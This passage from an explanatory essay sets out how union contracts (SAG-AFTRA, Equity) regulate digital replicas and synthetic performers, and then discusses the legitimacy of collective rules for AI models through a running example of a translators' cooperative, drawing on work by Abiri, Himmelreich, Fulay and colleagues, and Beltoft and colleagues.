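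If a producer breaks the contract, the union can take the dispute to an arbitrator, a private judge whose decision both sides have agreed to accept. The union expects arbitrators to use legal precedent to decide whether a description was "reasonably specific". But the remedy may be limited. *Read Full SAG-AFTRA Deal Summary Released Ahead of Ratification Vote*, on the 2023 deal, lists only monetary damages for claims about replicas of background actors, so an arbitrator could make a studio pay an extra whose replica it misused but could not make it remove the scene.

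In 2025 the union extended similar rules to other industries. Johnston, Rothaus and colleagues (2025), in *New SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contract Is Now in Effect*, report that the advertising contract sets terms for creating and using replicas, and that the two sides agreed without a strike. The video game contract came only after a strike of almost a year. The law firm FKKS explains in *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement* that companies must pay for each line a vocal replica generates, counting about ten words as a line. Within 90 days of a game's release, they must also report which characters used replicas and how they calculated the pay. A performer can compare this report with the game, which makes a breach easier to detect.

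Besides going to arbitration, SAG-AFTRA can file charges with the US labour board, as it did in May 2025 over an AI version of Darth Vader's voice in the game *Fortnite*. In its statement, the union supported the right of performers and their estates to license replicas, but objected that the game company had replaced other performers' work without notifying the union or bargaining with it. In the union's view, consent from the person imitated does not remove the company's obligations to the actors who used to imitate Darth Vader.

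The film and television contract that took effect in July 2026 extended its protections to replicas made from ordinary footage without a scan, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). The contract also bars producers from using a replica during a strike if the use requires consent and the performer could refuse to work. Without that rule, studios could weaken a strike by generating the strikers' performances. TRT World reports a similar protection for video game performers, who can suspend their consent to new material during a strike.

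Under another clause, a producer who transfers a replica remains responsible for how the new owner uses it, unless the union approves the new owner and that owner accepts the same obligations, including arbitration. A use-restricting licence also requires people to pass on its terms, but often nobody notices when they don't, whereas this clause gives the original producer a financial reason to make sure the terms are passed on.

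The contract also covers "synthetics", AI-generated characters who resemble no identifiable performer. The best known is Tilly Norwood. No individual can refuse consent for a synthetic, so only a collective can object on behalf of the actors it might replace. Producers have agreed not to put one in a human role unless it adds "significant additional value", even compared with a replica of a real performer. They must also notify the union and bargain with it first.

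If a producer breaks these terms, the union can seek damages greater than the wage a human would have earned. Damages equal to the wage may not deter a producer who doesn't expect to get caught. If the wage is w and the chance of getting caught is q, damages must exceed w/q to make obeying the contract cheaper. With a wage of $10,000 and a one in four chance of discovery, damages must exceed $40,000. The translators could use the same calculation to set a penalty for their host, with the party's fee in place of the wage.

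TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* reports that the contract does not define "significant additional value". The union's chief negotiator expects bargaining and arbitration to take about a month, and thinks the delay and uncertainty will discourage producers. The same delay and uncertainty might also discourage the union from bringing a weak case. Studios had refused a simpler rule that would have required them to pay into a fund whenever they used a synthetic performer.

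SAG-AFTRA members approved the contract by 91.42 per cent, but only 19.25 per cent returned a ballot, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*. Fewer than 18 per cent of eligible members voted for it. Facebook would have treated a vote with such low turnout as advisory, but the studios must follow the contract because they signed it.

In November 2026, SAG-AFTRA reached a tentative deal with Netflix, which has had a separate contract since 2019 (Fuster, 2026, *SAG-AFTRA Reaches Tentative Deal With Netflix on Stand-Alone Contract*). In Britain, the performers' union Equity agreed terms with Pact, which represents producers. *Actors in UK to get more rights over their 'digital replicas'* (Cedar News, 2026) reports that producers would get permission to use a replica only for a specific project. *Equity secures AI protections for performers* (Creamer,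 2026) adds that almost 8,000 members could vote on the offer until 30 November, and that Equity recommended accepting it. Equity's members had earlier voted for possible industrial action to support their demands.

These contracts bind only the companies that sign them, not a stranger who downloads an adapter of an actor's face. They also regulate training much less. Under the 2026 terms, a producer that sells an outside company the right to train a publicly available AI system on performances must notify the union and, if asked, discuss the licence, including any payment, but the union cannot veto the sale.

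The translators have a similar source of power if their host needs new translations to keep the model up to date. They would still need several of the mechanisms below, because their contract covers the host and its clients but not a copy of the model that a member keeps at home.

| Mechanism | Who can trigger it | Against whom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use-restricting licence | The licensor | Users and distributors who break its terms | Loss of permission, a court order or damages |
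| Likeness law | The person imitated, sometimes heirs or a record company | People who exploit the imitation and, in some places, those who distribute the tool | A court order or damages |
| Removal request | The person depicted or a representative | The website | Removal of the image |
| Website's own rules | The website | The uploader | Removal of the model or a closed account |
| Payment pressure | The payment firm | The website | Loss of card payments |
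| Certification | The owner of the mark | Anyone who uses the mark falsely | An order to stop using the mark, with no effect on unmarked copies |
| Published instructions and independent tests | Anyone with access | The operator | Bad publicity, or evidence for a contract claim |
| Audit of logs | An auditor named in a contract | The operator and its clients | Whatever penalty the contract sets |
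| Prompt Commons veto | Organisations representing affected groups | A prompt that led to a harmful output | Quarantine until review |
| Union contract | The union | Producers who signed it | Arbitration, usually for money |
| Translators' hosting contract | The cooperative | The host | An arbitrator's decision, or moving the model elsewhere |

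## Legitimacy

The host now turns away every campaign, as the ban requires. As a result, one of the translators has lost the third of her income that came from checking election material. She voted against the ban. She knows the vote was valid and the contract binds the host, but she wants to know why she should accept the rule.

A stakeholder can accept a rule without agreeing with it. If the collective bans some use of the model, she can obey the ban while thinking it foolish and campaigning to repeal it. If she works around it, for example by running a copy of the model at home, she no longer accepts it. The ban is legitimate if she has good reason not to work around it, apart from the fear of getting caught.

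*Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of legitimacy that people often confuse. Sociological legitimacy is people's belief that an authority is rightful. Normative legitimacy depends on whether the authority actually meets the values that people use to justify power. The translator might think the ban is legitimate because she wrongly believes everyone voted, or reject a fair decision because of a false rumour about the count.

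### Popular, lawful and beneficial rules

A host could survey the 300 translators, find out which rule most of them prefer and impose it. The rule would be popular, but the translators would not have decided anything. *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms* (2022) makes a similar objection to "Democratic AI", a project that used machine learning to design an economic mechanism most people would prefer. The paper argues that democracy involves more than majority voting and finding the most popular policy.

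Following the rules is not enough to make a decision legitimate either. Facebook followed its own rules when it abolished users' votes in 2012, because turnout had been far below the required threshold. Users could still complain that the company had set a threshold they had no realistic chance of reaching.

Good results also do not settle whether a rule is legitimate. OpenAI's refusal to let its models write individually targeted political content may have protected voters, but that does not show that OpenAI was entitled to decide for them. New Global Politics' *Democratizing AI* describes the core of democracy as a fair, free and equal procedure for deciding matters of public concern. A company can widen access to AI and share more of its benefits without giving people such a procedure.

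### Participation, procedure and results

Political scientists often trace legitimacy to who takes part in a decision (input legitimacy), how they make it (throughput legitimacy), and what results from it (output legitimacy).

*A Relational Justification of AI Democratization* (Wielinga and Buijsman, 2024) uses a criminal trial to illustrate how results can justify a procedure. On this view, a trial procedure is justified if it convicts the guilty, and only the guilty, often enough. By the same standard, the translators should stop voting if an expert could write better rules. This standard works when people agree on what counts as a good result, but the translators disagree about that.

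Wielinga and Buijsman think that people also have reasons to value a procedure apart from its results. They cite an experiment in which groups used an algorithm to divide goods among themselves. Explaining the algorithm did not make people think it fairer, but letting them discuss and change the division did, even though 80 per cent of the groups changed nothing. People may have valued the chance to be heard, though Wielinga and Buijsman concede that discussion might instead have convinced them that the division was already the best available.

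One case for participation draws on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young. In her account, people are dominated when others set the conditions under which they act and they have no control over those others in return. This is true even if they are treated well, so a kind and competent operator would still owe its users some control.

### An argument for accepting a collective's rules

The case for a stakeholder collective can be set out as an argument:

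1. People affected by a model's rules are owed a say in them.
2. The collective represents those people.
3. Its procedure is fair.
4. Its decision takes effect.
5. Therefore, its rules deserve acceptance.

The conclusion does not follow, because the premises put no limit on what the collective may decide. The translators could vote, by a fair procedure, to let clients use the model to harass one of their colleagues, and she would have no reason to accept that decision. The argument needs a further premise that the rule respects everyone's basic rights. The ban on political advertising probably meets this condition, since parties can still hire human translators. Each of the other premises is open to dispute.

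### Who is owed a say

The all-affected principle supports the opening premise, but Himmelreich (2023), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, denies that AI needs this kind of legitimation. According to Wielinga and Buijsman, Himmelreich argues that a system would need such legitimation if, for example, it coerced people or had a pervasive impact on their lives. Himmelreich thinks AI never has such an impact by itself, because it always belongs to an institution that already has the relevant power.

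Holly+ fits this view well. Artists could release a rejected song anyway, so it is hard to see why the general public was owed a vote. Wielinga and Buijsman reply that some institutions get their power from AI. A search engine or social network could not exist without its algorithms, and the same seems true of a chatbot with a billion users. The premise is therefore plausible for models that people cannot easily avoid, but much weaker for an artist's voice model.

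Himmelreich has four more objections, which apply even if people are owed a say:

- **Public participation duplicates existing government.** This is convincing for fraud, which legislatures have already banned. It is less convincing where no elected body has made a decision. Wielinga and Buijsman cite Dutch municipalities in which civil servants developed algorithms on their own authority.
- **It takes resources, which leads to injustice.** The people with most to lose often have the least time, money and freedom to organise. Wielinga and Buijsman accept this and suggest paying participants, and finding other ways to represent people who cannot take part. They add a worry of their own, that participants may do work that mainly helps a company sell its product.
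- **It is morally short-sighted.** The public can overlook serious problems. The participants in OpenAI's study, for example, could not see the effects of political targeting on a large scale.
- **It is the wrong remedy for injustice.** If a model treats a minority badly, for instance, a vote in which that minority is outnumbered may not help. Wielinga and Buijsman would guarantee oppressed groups representation and require decision makers to give their views due weight.

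Himmelreich would rather improve the administrative and executive parts of democratic government than add more public participation. In *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) identify eight sceptical arguments that they consider initially plausible but mistaken, though they grant that democratising AI may have drawbacks.

Himmelreich's case against public participation is strongest where a capable public agency could make the decision. The faults of participation matter less when the realistic alternative is a company deciding alone, as with most rules for chatbots.

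### Who can speak for the public

The participants in Collective Constitutional AI were all Americans already familiar with generative AI. If Anthropic had trained Claude on their constitution, it would also have applied to users in Brazil and India, who were not consulted. The participants therefore did not represent Claude's users as a whole, and it is doubtful that they represented even Americans.

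Abiri thinks a better sample would not be enough. In a democracy, people accept constitutional law partly because they see themselves as its authors and can argue over its meaning. A company's constitution lacks this connection to a political community, however good its principles are. Abiri compares it with Facebook's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews decisions about what people may post. The board can follow careful procedures, but its authority still comes from Facebook.

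AI is also opaque, since people often cannot find out why a model gave a particular answer. Publishing a constitution helps them judge the system as a whole but not individual answers.

Abiri's remedy is "public constitutional AI", in which each country or other jurisdiction writes a constitution and requires, or strongly encourages, developers to train their most powerful models on it. After a public education campaign, anyone could submit proposals. A smaller group of experts, officials and stakeholder representatives would then draft the text in private so they could bargain freely. Finally, the public would ratify it, perhaps in a referendum.

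New AI courts would hear complaints that a system had violated the constitution. Developers cannot retrain a model after every ruling, so they would use the collected rulings as examples when training later models. Regulators could fine developers for not complying, or protect compliant developers from some lawsuits. Independent auditors would test the models.

This would fill two gaps in Collective Constitutional AI, which offered participants neither a vote on the finished document nor a way to appeal. An AI court could have ruled that the clause against scary responses did not cover fiction, and the next model could have learned from the ruling.

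Abiri calls the proposal a thought experiment. It assumes that training a model on a constitution works as developers claim, which is a large assumption given how poorly the small model that Kyrychenko and colleagues tested followed its principles. Companies may also refuse to train a separate model for each country, and small countries may be unable to make them. In the United States, a court might treat compulsory training on a public text as compelled speech. The translators' leaflets are also a difficulty because they may go to voters in several countries, who could not all share authorship of any one national constitution.

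### Who designs the first procedure

Volunteers voted on what open-source AI requires, but the Open Source Initiative's organisers chose the cutoff that kept training datasets off the list of requirements. The organisers may have counted every vote correctly, but the volunteers had not authorised the cutoff used to turn their votes into requirements.

Every new collective must choose who votes and how to count the votes before it can hold any vote that could authorise those choices. Beltoft and colleagues take from the political theorist Jon Elster the point that the authority that would legitimate a founding cannot exist before the founding.

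A later vote does not fully solve the problem, because the founders' choice of voting method can determine whether that method is kept. Suppose the translators' ten most prolific members hold 400 of 1,000 governance tokens and want to keep voting by token, while the other 290 members want one vote each. If the cooperative counts people and everyone votes, one vote each wins by 290 to 10. If it counts tokens, and the others use only a fifth of their 600, token voting wins by 400 to 120.

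Abiri's proposal avoids some of this difficulty by letting a legislature or public agency, which already has a mandate, start the process. A cooperative with members in several countries has no such body. It could require its first procedure to win approval under both ways of counting, which would probably force the two sides to compromise. It could also make the founding rules expire after a year. Beltoft and colleagues ask founders at least to be honest about who is designing the process, what mandate they have and how they are held accountable.

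A collective can be legitimate even if its founding was imperfect, or no state or club would be legitimate. But an imperfect founding gives members a good reason to demand that the founders' choices be easy to change.

### Decisions without effect

Serpentine can license the choirs' recordings for commercial use without asking the singers. If it did, the singers' vote would give them no reason to accept the result, because Serpentine would have made the decision.

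Advisory votes can be useful and honest, and Beltoft and colleagues agree that asking for input without a duty to act on it is not automatically illegitimate. But organisers should not present the resulting rule as the public's own. Beltoft and colleagues call the abuse of such a process "participation washing" and admit that it is hard to prevent by design.

### Why people accept decisions they dislike

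Whether people accept a rule is a separate question from whether they should. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (July 2026), Abiri focuses on acceptance and treats legitimacy as people's recognition of the power they are subject to. Social media companies let far more people publish, yet the public kept asking why a few firms should set the rules for speech. Abiri expects the same conflict over AI, even if the models are safe and useful.

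The paper distinguishes two ways law can help. "Thin" legality consists of legal forms, such as public, stable rules that officials apply consistently. "Thick" legality also requires that a political community write the rules, hear the reasons for them and be able to challenge them. OpenAI's published Model Spec has some thin legality, but the public does not write it.

Abiri cites research in China in which thin legality, meaning legal form without guaranteed rights or independent courts, made policies seem more legitimate to respondents. This included online censorship, although signs of fair treatment had a larger effect. The finding shows a limit of defining legitimacy as recognition, because censors can win acceptance without deserving it. Abiri also warns of "legitimacy-washing", in which organisations display policies and review boards that change little.

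Abiri recommends that governments earn recognition for AI rules by placing them in institutions people already regard as authoritative and explaining them in familiar forms, such as a plain-language rulebook with a log of changes. People should also be able to have decisions reviewed impartially. The translator who lost work, for example, could ask an outside reviewer whether a rejected job really was political advertising. She would get an answer with reasons by a fixed date, and the job back if the host was wrong.

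### An experiment on losers' consent

In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026) tested ways to strengthen losers' consent, the willingness of people who lose a decision to accept it as legitimate. In their study, 181 people in the United States voted on three proposals: a minimum wage of $30 an hour, the use of race and gender in hiring to combat inequality, and a strong preference for hiring domestic workers.

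Some participants had earlier done a 45-minute spoken interview with an AI system about their lives and opinions. Some explored a map that placed interviewees according to how strongly a language model predicted they would support each proposal. They had to look at three interviewees, with low, medium and high predicted support, and could listen to recordings of them describing their experiences. 42 participants had both the interview and the map, 48 had only the interview, 44 had only the map and 47 had neither.

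Every participant then learned that each decision had gone against them. The researchers had fixed these outcomes in advance and chosen the people shown on each participant's map so that the average matched the announced result.

Among participants who had not been interviewed, the map raised trust in the decision by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of how it was reached by 0.77. Willingness to abide by the decision rose by 0.34 standard deviations, though this result is less certain (p = 0.06). Support for the policies themselves did not measurably change.

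The map raised trust much less among people who had been interviewed. The researchers' equation subtracts 0.53 for participants who had both the interview and the map, leaving an increase of only 0.71 − 0.53 = 0.18. The interview did make people feel more heard, by 0.51 standard deviations among those who did not see the map. Fulay and colleagues suggest that interviewed participants felt more invested and so reacted worse to losing. If so, the map might do little to raise trust among the translators, who have put years of work into the pool.

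The comparison also gave the map an advantage. Participants without it learned almost nothing about how others had voted or why, so almost any explanation might have helped them. The decisions had no real consequences.

The map increased trust in a process whose outcome the researchers had already chosen. One participant who had not seen the map suspected that the process was "rigged", and was right about the results. A company could use the same kind of map to win acceptance for a decision it had already made, so high trust in a decision is not evidence that the decision deserves trust.

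### Recording disagreement in the rules

Beltoft and colleagues propose that an AI constitution record disagreement openly. Its drafters would mark each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined. A provision is settled if nobody has a material objection after discussion, and underdetermined if the drafters deliberately leave a question for later.

A provision is contested if disagreement over it persists after people have discussed the facts, belongs to a group rather than to scattered individuals, and concerns values rather than something evidence could settle. Whoever proposes contested status must show that all three conditions are met. For a contested provision, the constitution contains a primary text and at least one minority text, with a record of who supported each and why. The same body drafts the primary and minority texts, because a different body might write the minority's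 version badly.

Suppose all 300 translators vote again and keep the ban by 170 to 130. Most of the 130 work in small languages, where elections provide much of the paid work, and they would allow political advertising that carries a label. The cooperative might mark its rules like this:

| Provision | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The model must not invent quotations from candidates | Settled | No member objects |
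| The model must not write political advertising | Contested | Translators in small languages still object, after full discussion, on grounds of fairness to small parties and their voters |
| Whether a charity's referendum appeal counts as political advertising | Underdetermined | National laws differ, so the answer depends on where the appeal will appear |

Some of the members' arguments would not qualify. If they disagree about whether leaflets drive away other clients, they can look at the bookings.

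When the charity places its order, someone must still answer the question that the rules leave open. Caputo cites the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who held that judges must balance competing interests where rules and precedents do not settle a case. Here the host would balance the interests, unless the cooperative appoints someone else.

The contested ban is harder to apply. Beltoft and colleagues say that the minority text has the same standing as the primary one, but leave the model's behaviour to those who train and deploy it. They suggest three possibilities. The model could present the range of reasonable views, which would help a user who asks whether machines should write campaign leaflets, but not a party that wants one written. It could follow the majority's text by default and the minority's in some settings, such as a separate service for small languages. That would give the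 minority real power, but the majority would no longer have a complete ban. Or the model could refer each order to a person, who would need instructions about which text to follow, because both cannot apply to the same leaflet.

### What recorded dissent can do for the minority

Beltoft and colleagues compare minority texts with dissenting opinions in constitutional courts, which later majorities sometimes adopt. For the translator who lost work, the record would preserve a workable alternative to raise at the next review. It would also stop the cooperative from claiming a consensus that does not exist. If translators in small languages repeatedly lost votes, the record would help them show the pattern and ask whether another group had captured the process.

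None of this restores her income. The conditions for contested status also make the remedy unreliable. A lone objector cannot qualify, and people who have just lost must prove that their disagreement counts. The body that rejected their position may then decide whether to record it. In Beltoft and colleagues' simulation, the committee granted only 82 per cent of genuine claims of disagreement even when no citizens were hostile. They attribute this to the committee's limited time.

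They did not test whether recorded dissent makes real people more willing to accept a decision. The interviews that Fulay and colleagues held after their experiment offer some indirect evidence. Participants wanted to know why a proposal had passed or failed, and they wanted chances to revise it or vote again. One complained that majority support was "not a reason" for a decision. A minority text would show that the cooperative had understood the objection, but the majority would also have to answer it.

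Recorded dissent seems most useful when it comes with a real chance to change the rule. The cooperative could make the ban lapse after a year unless members voted to renew it, with the minority's text on the same ballot. Meanwhile, it could offer other editing work first to those who had lost election jobs.
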